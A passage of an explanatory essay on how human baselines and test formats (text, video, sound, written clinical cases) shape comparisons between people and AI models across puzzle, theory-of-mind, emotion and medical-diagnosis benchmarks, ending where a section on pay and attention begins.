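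*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a more direct test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of one game with each frame given as a table of 4,096 numbers, and failed after 200 to 300 actions. With a picture of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, close to the human baseline of about 10. This is the opposite of the ConceptARC result, where models did much worse with pictures than with digits. The larger grid may explain the reversal, or the newer model may be better at reading images. But the test is a single trial of one model on one level by an independent researcher, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. A winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 competition lets its model view the picture, the text grid or an enlarged part of the board at any point.

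## Judging beliefs, emotions and relationships from text, video and sound

Some benchmarks of social judgement, unlike ConceptARC, have human scores for several formats, and in two of them people scored higher with text alone than with video alone. The text in both comes from a computer simulation that tracks everything in the scene, including things a viewer cannot see or has to work out. In a third benchmark, people given only text have to guess, because the transcript leaves out the evidence they need.

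The first two benchmarks measure theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know, believe and want. In the best-known test of it, children hear a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the box has confused what Sally believes with where the marble is. This is a false-belief item, because Sally still believes the marble is in the basket. In a true-belief version, Sally watches Anne move the marble and will look in the box. A good test needs both, since someone who always names the basket would get every false-belief item right without thinking about what Sally believes.

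### Looking for a cupcake

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) moved this kind of problem to a simulated apartment. In each of 134 videos, a computer-generated person walks around looking for something. The text version lists what is in every cabinet and appliance, then describes what the person does. Each of the 600 questions is about the person's beliefs or goals and has two possible answers.

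In one true-belief item, Elizabeth has opened and closed the oven and four kitchen cabinets, and is now walking towards the fridge, "preparing to open it". The task is to judge whether, if she wants a bottle of wine, she thinks there is one in the fridge. She probably thinks so, because she would otherwise have little reason to go there, and the fridge does contain wine. In a false-belief item, Jennifer is assumed to want a cupcake and is about to open a cabinet in the living room. She probably thinks there is a cupcake in the cabinet, but there isn't.

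Both answers come from asking which belief makes the action more likely. Jin and colleagues wrote a program that makes this comparison explicitly, using a small language model to estimate the probabilities. In a further item, Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open a microwave that does not contain one. The program's estimate was

P(opens microwave | thinks a glass is inside) / P(opens microwave | thinks no glass is inside) = 1.82

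so it correctly chose the first belief, even though that belief is false.

For the human baseline, 180 people on Prolific answered a random sample of 120 questions. Five people answered each question from the text alone, five from the video alone, and five from both. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Who took the test | Text | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, true belief | 96.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
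| People, false belief | 95.8% | 64.3% | 96.7% |
| People, belief inferred from a longer search | 81.3% | 86.4% | 100% |
| People, goals | 74.0% | 64.6% | 88.5% |
| People, all questions | 82.5% | 68.9% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 (text) and GPT-4V (video, both), all questions | 48.0% | 46.0% | 44.0% |

GPT-4 got 97% of the true-belief items right from the text but only 12% of the false-belief items, apparently because it assumed that people know what is in a closed cabinet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the model scores are out of date, but the human scores are still useful.

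On the true-belief and false-belief items, people with only the text did as well as people who also had the video, and about 30 percentage points better than people with only the video. One likely reason is that the text includes information that viewers have to infer. For example, it states that Elizabeth is preparing to open the fridge, while a viewer sees a figure walking across a kitchen and has to judge where she is heading and why. Readers need only a short step of reasoning after that.

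A video can also lack information, such as what is inside a closed cabinet or hidden behind furniture. Results from the program that compared probabilities give some evidence that this matters. Jin and colleagues gave it the correct label for every visible object, so it was unlikely to mistake a plate for a bowl. Its best version still scored 61.2% from the video, compared with 70.5% from the text and 76.7% from both. The comparison with people is loose, because people, unlike the program, can guess what a closed fridge is likely to contain.

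Goals were harder to infer from text, and adding the video raised people's score by 14.5 points. In one item, Emily opens a cabinet and moves on to another, and the question is whether she wants a cupcake or a wine glass. According to the text, there is a wine glass on a kitchen table and a cupcake in the microwave. In the video, she walks past the wine glass without picking it up, a detail missing from the text.

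Another kind of goal question seems to have been difficult for a different reason. In one example, Mary opens the first kitchen cabinet and closes it again without taking anything, and the options are that she wants a bag of chips or a condiment bottle. The text gives enough information to answer, because it states that the chips were in the first cabinet. But this detail is in the middle of a long inventory, well before the description of Mary's search, and the reader has to connect the two passages. People got 65.0% of these questions right from the text, 76.7% from the video and 83.3% from both. The text seems to have been harder because people had to search it for the relevant details, a difficulty Larkin and Simon described. But the sample probably included only about 15 questions of this kind, so the gap between text and video could be chance.

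Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) object in *MuMA-ToM* that both channels in MMToM-QA cover every aspect of the scene, which makes it hard to tell what only one of them provides. Their benchmark deliberately divides the information between text and video. In one item, the text describes David putting a book on a desk, and the video then shows Sarah moving it to a coffee table. The question is what Sarah thinks David wanted. This design is good for testing whether a model can combine text and video, but it would be poor for comparing the two formats, because a reader without the video would not know that Sarah moved the book.

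### Seeing through an open door

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* that nobody can tell from an MMToM-QA video alone whether the person saw an object. Their benchmark, GridToM, uses a simpler world, which makes it easier to see what the text contributes. Its videos show two characters moving between three rooms on a small grid, seen from above. In the false-belief stories, a closed door blocks the main character's view of an event, while in the true-belief stories the door is open and the character knows what happened. The text describes the same events and gives information about what each character can perceive.

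Twelve people each answered 100 samples. Li and colleagues explained the rule about doors before the video-only test, so that nobody would be at a disadvantage without the text.

| Who took the test | Text | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, true belief | 98.0% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| People, false belief | 98.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, true belief | 14.2% | 69.6% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, false belief | 100% | 30.4% | 100% |

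People made almost no mistakes except on true-belief stories in the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the open door misled them. In these stories, a character perceives everything beyond an open door, while a real person looking through a doorway sees only part of the next room. A viewer who relies on experience may decide that the character missed the event and answer wrongly. The same assumption leads to the right answer in the false-belief stories, where the character did miss the event.

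These errors are therefore weak evidence about whether people can infer beliefs. The viewers probably reasoned sensibly from a different idea of what the character could see, much like the readers who assumed that Donna had kissed Molly back. With only twelve participants, a few such viewers could also lower the average. If two had got every true-belief video wrong and the others had made no mistakes, the score would have been 83.3%.

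The text prevents the misunderstanding but also narrows the task. Working out what somebody can see from where they are standing is an important part of understanding what they know. Readers get this from the text, so they only have to infer what the character believes from what the character perceived. The 98% for text measures that inference well, while the 84.6% for video also includes the earlier step, which an unrealistic rule complicates.

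The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Except when it had only the video, GPT-4o answered as if the main character never knew what had happened. Li and colleagues suspect that models had learned the usual pattern of false-belief stories and applied it everywhere. On a benchmark with only false-belief items, GPT-4o would have had a perfect score from text, slightly above the human score.

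One model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, beat people on both kinds of story when the questions were first-order, meaning they asked what a character believes. It got all of these right from the text, about two points above the human score. On second-order questions, which ask what one character thinks another believes, it scored 75.6% for true beliefs and 71.1% for false ones, while people stayed near 98%. The narrow lead on first-order questions would be a poor basis for ranking the model above people at theory of mind, because people had almost no room to improve and a few slips while reading would account for the difference.

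### Friends or strangers

A transcript of a conversation usually leaves out information, whereas the text in the stories about doors gave readers extra information. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge whether two speakers already knew each other. They used 96 clips of 20 seconds each, half of them with strangers. Every pair was playing the same ice-breaker game, in which one person asks a question like "Would you rather fly or be invisible?" and they discuss the answer.

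In free conversation, friends may mention a shared holiday, while strangers may ask each other what they do for a living. The game was chosen so that everyone discusses the same kind of hypothetical question and their words reveal little about whether they are friends. Most of the evidence is in how they talk, such as how quickly they reply or whether they laugh together. Earlier studies that Girard and colleagues cite found that people can distinguish friends from strangers using short audio clips or silent video.

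One group read the transcripts, another listened to the sound, and a third watched the video with sound. Each group had just over 90 people, and each person judged 32 clips. Girard and colleagues also tested 26 models from seven companies, though not every model could take every format.

| Who took the test | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, individual average | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
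| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

(A majority vote of the human raters did better than the average individual, with 51.0%, 63.5% and 71.9%, and did not differ significantly from the best model in any format.)

Chance is enough to explain the best model's lead over people on transcripts. Its score of 56.2% does not differ significantly from guessing (p = .26), and it was the best of nine models. If nine models guessed at random between two answers for each of 96 clips, the best score would average about 58%. There is no good evidence that either people or models could do the task from the transcripts.

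A plain transcript of the ice-breaker game leaves out the length of a pause and the warmth of a voice, and people can't recover them with a pencil, extra time or practice. This loss puts the same limit on people and models, although a model may still score a little higher by luck or by making better use of what remains. ARC grids written as digits keep all the information but are awkward for people to read, and a change of format like this can lower people's scores while hardly affecting a model's.

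A practical check is whether a careful reader with unlimited time and paper could work out the answer. If so, the difficulty comes from the format, and aids or training should reduce it; otherwise, the text version has become a different test. Some of the lost information can also be restored. For example, Girard and colleagues could add pause lengths and the timing of laughter to the transcripts. If people's scores then rose towards the 56.3% they got from sound, this would show that timing was part of what they had been missing.

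People who read only the transcripts were not all guessing at random. The pairs they misjudged tended to be the ones that others misjudged from the sound, with a correlation of 0.52, and random guessing would not have produced that pattern. Readers were probably responding to something in the words that misled them about as often as it helped. People can therefore draw consistent conclusions from weak evidence and still score at chance on average.

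With sound, people clearly beat chance, and with video they gained about another 4.5 points. The best model score was 66.7% on both tests, but models that took both did not change in a consistent direction. Google's Gemini Pro fell from 66.7% to 57.3% when it got the video, while Google's Gemini Flash rose from 63.5% to 66.7%. This fits Girard and colleagues' conclusion that models make poor use of what they can see, but with 96 clips the changes are uncertain.

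The average person also scored below the best model with sound, by about ten points, and with video, by about six. People can therefore score lower even when they hear a real conversation instead of reading about it. Part of the gap comes from selection, because the table compares the average of all the people with the most accurate of several models, most of which were close to chance.

Accuracy also hides a difference in how people and models answered. With sound, the best model recognised 93.8% of the strangers but only 39.6% of the pairs who knew each other, because it said "stranger" most of the time. People got 55.5% and 57.2%. A standard way to separate the ability to tell two groups apart from a preference for one answer is

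d′ = z(share of familiar pairs called familiar) − z(share of strangers called familiar)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Somebody who answers at random gets about zero, however strongly they prefer one answer. With sound, d′ was 1.21 for the best model and 0.32 for the average person, so the model's lead did not come from its preference for "stranger". In a test where half the pairs are strangers, that preference actually costs it points.

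### Emotions on paper

Psychologists wrote some social tests for people as text, so these have no picture or recording to convert. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. They compared the models' scores with those of the people in the tests' original validation samples.

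In two of the tests, the test-taker identifies what somebody feels. In a typical item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for what he is likely to feel include relief, regret and joy. The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) has longer stories about people who feel two emotions at once or in succession. In the other three tests, the test-taker decides how to deal with an emotion. These are the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) and two parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), one about regulating one's own emotions at work and one about managing other people's.

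| Test | People in the validation sample | Human score | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | 200 | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 180 | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | 112 | 52% | 78% |
| GECo, own emotions | 149 | 56% | 86% |
| GECo, others' emotions | 149 | 45% | 75% |

On average, the models got 81% and people 56%. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar advantage for models on written social situations. People could read the original tests as their designers intended, so an awkward conversion to text cannot explain their lower scores.

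The human baseline depends partly on who took the tests. The STEU and STEM samples were Australian undergraduates, and the GEMOK sample came from Mechanical Turk. In another part of the same study, Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests to new participants on Prolific. Their scores on the three full-length tests were 68% for GEMOK-Blends, 54% for the GECo test about their own emotions, and 54% for the one about others' emotions. The first two scores are close to the original ones, but the last is nine points higher, which reduces the models' lead on that test from 30 points to 21. The models are still well ahead, so the choice of sample affects the size of the gap more than its direction.

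Schlegel and colleagues ran each of the six models ten times and treated the 60 runs as 60 test-takers in their significance tests. Repeated runs of one model tend to agree, so this overstates the amount of independent evidence. The problem doesn't matter much to the conclusion, because all six models scored above the validation samples on all five tests.

The models' lead is smallest, at 18 points, on the two tests of what somebody feels, and is between 26 and 30 points on the three tests of what to do or think. The GECo questions suggest one reason. In one of them, your boss ignores the success of a big project and complains that you neglected other work. You have to say what you think, and you get credit for answers such as reminding yourself of the client's praise, but not for thinking that the boss is always unfair and that you should consider quitting.

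People are supposed to choose the answers that best reflect what they would think. Someone who knows that brooding is unhelpful, but tends to brood, loses points for answering honestly. A model has no everyday experiences to report, and Schlegel and colleagues say it was instructed to choose the correct option. People may therefore have described their habits while the models picked the best strategy. Asking a new group of people for the most helpful thoughts instead of their own would show how much of the gap this difference in instructions explains. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the models also led on STEM, by 26 points, even though STEM already asks for the most effective action.

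The answer keys may also favour models. Experts chose the correct answers for STEM, while the keys for the other tests come largely from psychological theories of emotion and conflict. A model trained on a large psychological literature can be expected to agree with those theories. This knowledge is real and useful for giving advice, but someone who knows a theory of conflict management is not necessarily good at calming an angry colleague.

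These tests leave out perception. In one GEMOK-Blends story, Rachel is at a concert. Her heart starts to beat faster, she closes her eyes, and she wishes the moment would last forever. Someone standing next to her would see only the closed eyes, and might think she was tired. The story also includes her heartbeat and her wish, which nobody could observe. The reader has to match this description to the names of emotions, which requires knowing how emotions work but not noticing anything about Rachel.

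Schlegel and colleagues left out the part of the GECo test that covers recognising emotions from nonverbal cues. Their result therefore covers only understanding and managing emotions as described in words, which is a substantial part of emotional intelligence. Models may also do well on the missing part, since Schlegel and colleagues cite work claiming that automatic recognition of emotion from video, audio and text already matches human accuracy. The written tests cannot settle this, because they already describe the cues that a person would otherwise have to notice. Actors could perform the same stories on film, without a narrator to explain what the characters feel, and both people and models could take the test in each form. If people did better relative to the models on the filmed version, that would suggest that the written version had left out something people are good at.

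## Doctors tested on written cases and by text chat

A written medical case has a narrator, like the story about Rachel at the concert. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses one about a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with a fever and dangerously little oxygen in his blood. The summary says that imaging showed opacities in his lungs and that his haematocrit, the proportion of the blood made up of red cells, was 56.9%. The reader can't see the man or the scan, but somebody has already interpreted the scan and picked out one blood result from what were probably dozens. That choice suggests that the haematocrit matters, which a doctor at the bedside would have had to notice without help.

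A written case therefore leaves out evidence doctors would normally have, but comes with some of their work already done. This matters more than it does in a grid puzzle because hospitals and the public may rely on the scores to decide whether to trust a model's medical advice.

### Consultations by text chat

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 primary care doctors with AMIE, a language model Google trained for medical conversations. Half the doctors were in India and half in Canada, with a median of seven years' experience after specialist training. The researchers adapted a common medical exam in which actors play patients with a scripted illness.

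In each of 159 scenarios, an actor consulted a doctor and AMIE separately by text chat, in random order and without being told which was which. Each consultation could last up to 20 minutes. Afterwards, the doctor or AMIE ranked three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed next steps. Three specialists then rated both consultations without knowing who had conducted them.

AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', whether the specialists counted only the first on the list or all ten. The doctors listed 5.36 diagnoses on average while AMIE always gave ten, which could help AMIE when longer lists counted, but not when only the first diagnosis did. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including several to do with empathy.

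The doctors could not examine the patients, see their faces or hear their voices. AMIE lacked this evidence too, but it worked only with text, so the restriction took away skills that only the doctors had. The doctors were also new to consulting by live chat and had just two pilot sessions, whereas AMIE was trained on thousands of simulated chats. Both had the same time limit, but only the doctors had to type. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors might have done better with proper training, and warn against treating the study as representative of usual practice, even in telemedicine.

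One further result helps to show how much the chat format affected the diagnoses. Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked it for a diagnosis. It did about as well with these as with its own conversations, and better than the doctors had done. The doctors had therefore obtained the information AMIE needed, despite the unfamiliar format, but had drawn worse conclusions from it. (An automatic grader scored this comparison, though its results elsewhere in the study were close to the specialists'.)

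This makes it less likely that the chat format caused the whole diagnostic gap, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have done in person. Neither transcript includes signs a doctor could see or feel, such as a grey face or a tender abdomen. Typing may also have left the doctors less time to think.

The chat is a more convincing explanation for the empathy ratings. Doctors usually express concern partly through their voice and manner, and Tu and colleagues concede that losing these may have put the doctors at an unfair disadvantage. AMIE's replies were also much longer, which may have made it seem to be taking more time over the patient.

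Having another group of doctors see the same actors on video would show how much the text chat lowered the first group's performance. A later AMIE study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended the scenarios to three visits but kept the text chat.

### Difficult cases without outside help

Nori and colleagues, at Microsoft, turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive benchmark. The solver reads a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a single diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers. If the file has no result for a test, the model generates a plausible one, because replying "not available" would reveal that the test was not done in the original case. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

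The 21 doctors practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on cases from the 56 most recent.

| Who took the test | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
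| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are estimates for the visits and tests. MAI-DxO is Microsoft's software that makes one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests.

The models' scores cover all 304 cases, but if anything the models did better on the recent ones, so the difference in cases does not explain their lead. The models are also unlikely to have memorised the answers, because most of the recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

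The doctors had to do without several things they would normally have:

| What doctors normally have | Did the model go without it? |
|---|---|
| A patient to look at and examine | Yes, though both could ask for findings in words |
| Search engines, guidelines and textbooks | Apparently, but its training had covered a great deal of medical writing |
| Colleagues to consult | Yes for the plain models, but MAI-DxO simulated a panel |
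| Specialists to refer the patient to | Yes, but one model had knowledge of every specialty |

Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban searches, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer, but they acknowledge that the ban was unrealistic. They also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each. Doctors who ordered more tests tended to be more accurate, so some doctors may have stopped too soon. But even the best doctor got only 41% of cases right.

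The choice of cases probably explains more of this gap than the text format does. Doctors usually get laboratory results and scan reports in writing anyway. But the journal selects cases for their difficulty, and a primary care doctor would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a model should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease that wasn't there.

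Reference tools alone might not have closed the gap. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on five written cases about managing a patient's treatment, and it scored 86%. Doctors in an earlier study had a median score of 34% on the same cases, even though they could use ordinary resources such as internet search. On six diagnostic cases, the corresponding scores were 97% for o1-preview and 74% for doctors, but the confidence interval for the difference just included zero. The doctors and cases were different from Microsoft's, so these results give only a rough idea of how much a search engine would have helped.

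The patient in Microsoft's test was also unusually easy to interview, because the answers came from a file and were always true. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO's questions included one about hand sanitiser, the reply confirmed that he had drunk it, and the system solved the case for $795. The question was a good one, but a real patient might have denied drinking sanitiser, and a nurse might have noticed the empty bottle.

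### What written cases are good for

Written cases have been a standard test for diagnostic computer systems since Ledley and Lusted proposed them in 1959, and medical exams rely on them too. They give everyone the same information, so scores can't differ because one doctor's patient said more than another's. They also let researchers test the diagnosis of rare and dangerous conditions without putting anyone at risk.

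Some medical work is done in text. In an e-consultation, a specialist answers another doctor's written question without meeting the patient. Doctors also give second opinions from patient records. A written test reproduces this work fairly closely, so there is no reason to discount the model's lead just because the doctors couldn't see the patient.

Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on the cases of 79 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and the doctors gave second opinions based on the information available at three stages of care. Other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing their source, and could rarely guess it.

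| Who gave the second opinion | On arrival | After seeing the emergency doctor | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 65.8% | 69.6% | 79.7% |
| First doctor | 54.4% | 60.8% | 75.9% |
| Second doctor | 48.1% | 50.6% | 68.4% |

The percentages show how often the list of possible diagnoses included the right one or something very close. o1 led the better doctor by nine patients when patients arrived and by three when they were admitted. Two doctors are too few to show how doctors in general would do, but the information came from routine care rather than a polished teaching case.

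Brodeur and colleagues point out that the task was narrower than emergency medicine, where doctors mainly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. The records also contained the observations of staff who had met the patient, so o1 still depended on what other people had seen and asked.

### Real patients in a clinic

AMIE's lead over doctors did not reappear when it talked to real patients and the doctors saw them in the usual way. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report this in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which shares two authors with the emergency study. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 patients chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor or nurse practitioner then saw 98 of them, in person or remotely. After eight weeks, researchers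 used the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis.

AMIE listed the final diagnosis for 90% of the patients and ranked it first for 56%. There is no equivalent score for the clinicians. A score for them would have been partly circular, because the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test.

Blinded reviewers rated the quality of the diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the clinicians. They found no significant difference in the diagnoses, or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. Before the review, Brodeur and colleagues cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length so that AMIE could not benefit from offering more guesses.

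This comparison favoured the clinicians. They could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they also received the transcript of AMIE's conversation, including its suggested diagnoses, though some didn't have time to read it. AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues wanted to test each side in its most natural setting, which is a sensible way to compare the two services but not their reasoning. AMIE could still be better at interpreting a given transcript, but the result suggests that the 2025 result overstated the lead AMIE would have over doctors working normally.

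The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. A doctor watched every chat, ready to intervene, but never had to stop one.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

A model's medical advice also depends on how someone describes the problem to it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios, such as one about a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used their usual sources, most often a search engine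 or the National Health Service website.

The models did very well when given the scenario directly. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talks to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

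Information was lost at two points. Participants often left out symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. When the model did mention a relevant condition, participants often didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct, so participants had to pick out the right one without medical training.

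The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. In one example, two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a chatbot. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient would not have revealed the problem. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario did not predict real people's results.

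This is strong evidence that a model's score on a written case does not carry over to a conversation with an untrained user. No doctors interviewed the same participants, so the result does not show that doctors would have done better. The participants were also reading about symptoms instead of having them. That may have helped them, because the scenario had already put the symptoms into words, or it may have made it harder to judge which details mattered.

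The chatbots date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on written cases but are unsure whether their users will benefit. A system that conducts the interview itself, as AMIE was designed to do, might avoid some of the first loss. AMIE's results in Boston suggest that it can get enough information from real patients, although those patients were a different group with a different task. Most benchmark cases come with the interview already done, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap".

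Even on written cases, models can be better at naming an illness than at judging its urgency. Given the full scenario, the three models in the British study chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, also based on written cases, in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it for 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to how researchers set up the test, so an awkward format can lower a model's medical score as well as a doctor's.

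### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

Good written advice is also only useful if clinicians act on it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a model commented on clinicians' notes. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and the final notes included that advice in 67 of them.

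*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomised trial in the same network of clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a model. Reviewers judged the notes written with the model to be better. The odds that a note recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the model, and the treatment plans improved by a similar amount.

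Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. With so few failures, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the model's effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

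## How to run a human baseline that supports the comparison

Many of the doubts about the comparisons so far come from choices that researchers made before anyone answered a question, such as how many people to recruit or whether to let them reread the text. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers need to make these choices more carefully and report them in full. They drew on the measurement literature to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline, then turned the recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, although claims of "super-human" performance depend on these methods.

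Most language-model benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of benchmarks introduced in 445 conference articles, and recorded a human baseline in 146 cases and none in 305 (slightly more cases than articles). Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately well.

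AI companies also compare models with people in the reports they publish with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the parts of these reports that cover dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. A report with a human baseline must at least give the number of participants, their qualifications and their scores. For full credit, it must also explain how the company recruited the participants, give the uncertainty in their scores, and disclose any important differences between the tests that people and the model took. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer some other point of comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could get full credit for honestly describing a poor baseline.

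In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but couldn't judge how good the model was. Reed and his co-authors added published scores from human experts. Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three.

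### Who takes part

Participants should come from the group the claim is about, such as virologists for a claim that a model beats virologists, or a broad sample of adults for a claim about people in general. "Expert" is too vague on its own, so STREAM requires a specific field and level of experience. Its example answer describes 15 fictional biologists, 13 of them based in the United States, by discipline, years of work and laboratory experience.

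Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, give examples of claims based on much less evidence. A well-known claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images relied on a single human annotator. For some of the language tests in the popular SuperGLUE benchmark, Cowley and colleagues could not find out how many people had taken part. They also advise against using members of the research team as participants, because team members know how the task is supposed to work. BLINK's human score on IQ-style puzzles has this problem, since it came from its authors.

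Researchers can estimate in advance how many people they need. If individual scores have a standard deviation of SD, the number of people required for a 95% margin of error of m is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 × SD / m)²

The scores of the nine people who took the letter-string matrices had a standard deviation of 0.167, which left their average uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. The researchers would have needed about 43 people to reduce the margin to 5 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many.

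As with the letter strings, this calculation has to count people, not answers. Cowley and colleagues tested their advice in an experiment with 134 participants and gave a 95% interval of 94.3% to 94.8% for one of the human averages. That is about as wide as the interval would be if every answer were treated as independent. The uncertainty about how another 134 people would do is probably larger.

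### Instructions and practice

People normally get instructions and a few practice questions before a test, while researchers often give a model the test questions with no preparation. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case where this difference seems to have decided the result. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on the grammar of nested sentences. In "The keys that the man by the doors holds are heavy", for example, the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the other nouns in between.

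Lampinen objected in 2023 that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. He added a few examples to the models' prompts to give them a similar introduction. The models then did as well as people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

People are usually the ones who lack preparation for a text-only version of a perceptual task, such as ARC grids written as digits. Lampinen's argument applies here too. If it is fair to give a few examples to a model that doesn't know the task, people who don't know the notation should get some help with it.

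Giving people and models the same worked examples doesn't give them the same experience, because no practice session can match a model's training and a model can't draw on a lifetime of moving around rooms. More realistically, researchers can let people practise until they stop improving, then report the scores from before and after practice separately. If people start at 50% and reach 70%, their average of about 60% mostly reflects how long the experiment lasted. The monster version of the Tower of Hanoi shows why practice matters, since people solved it quickly once they had learned its rules.

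The practice questions should teach the notation without giving away the rules in the test. In grid puzzles, for example, people could practise turning rows of digits into coloured squares and back. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to check whether people understand the instructions.

### Pay, attention and time

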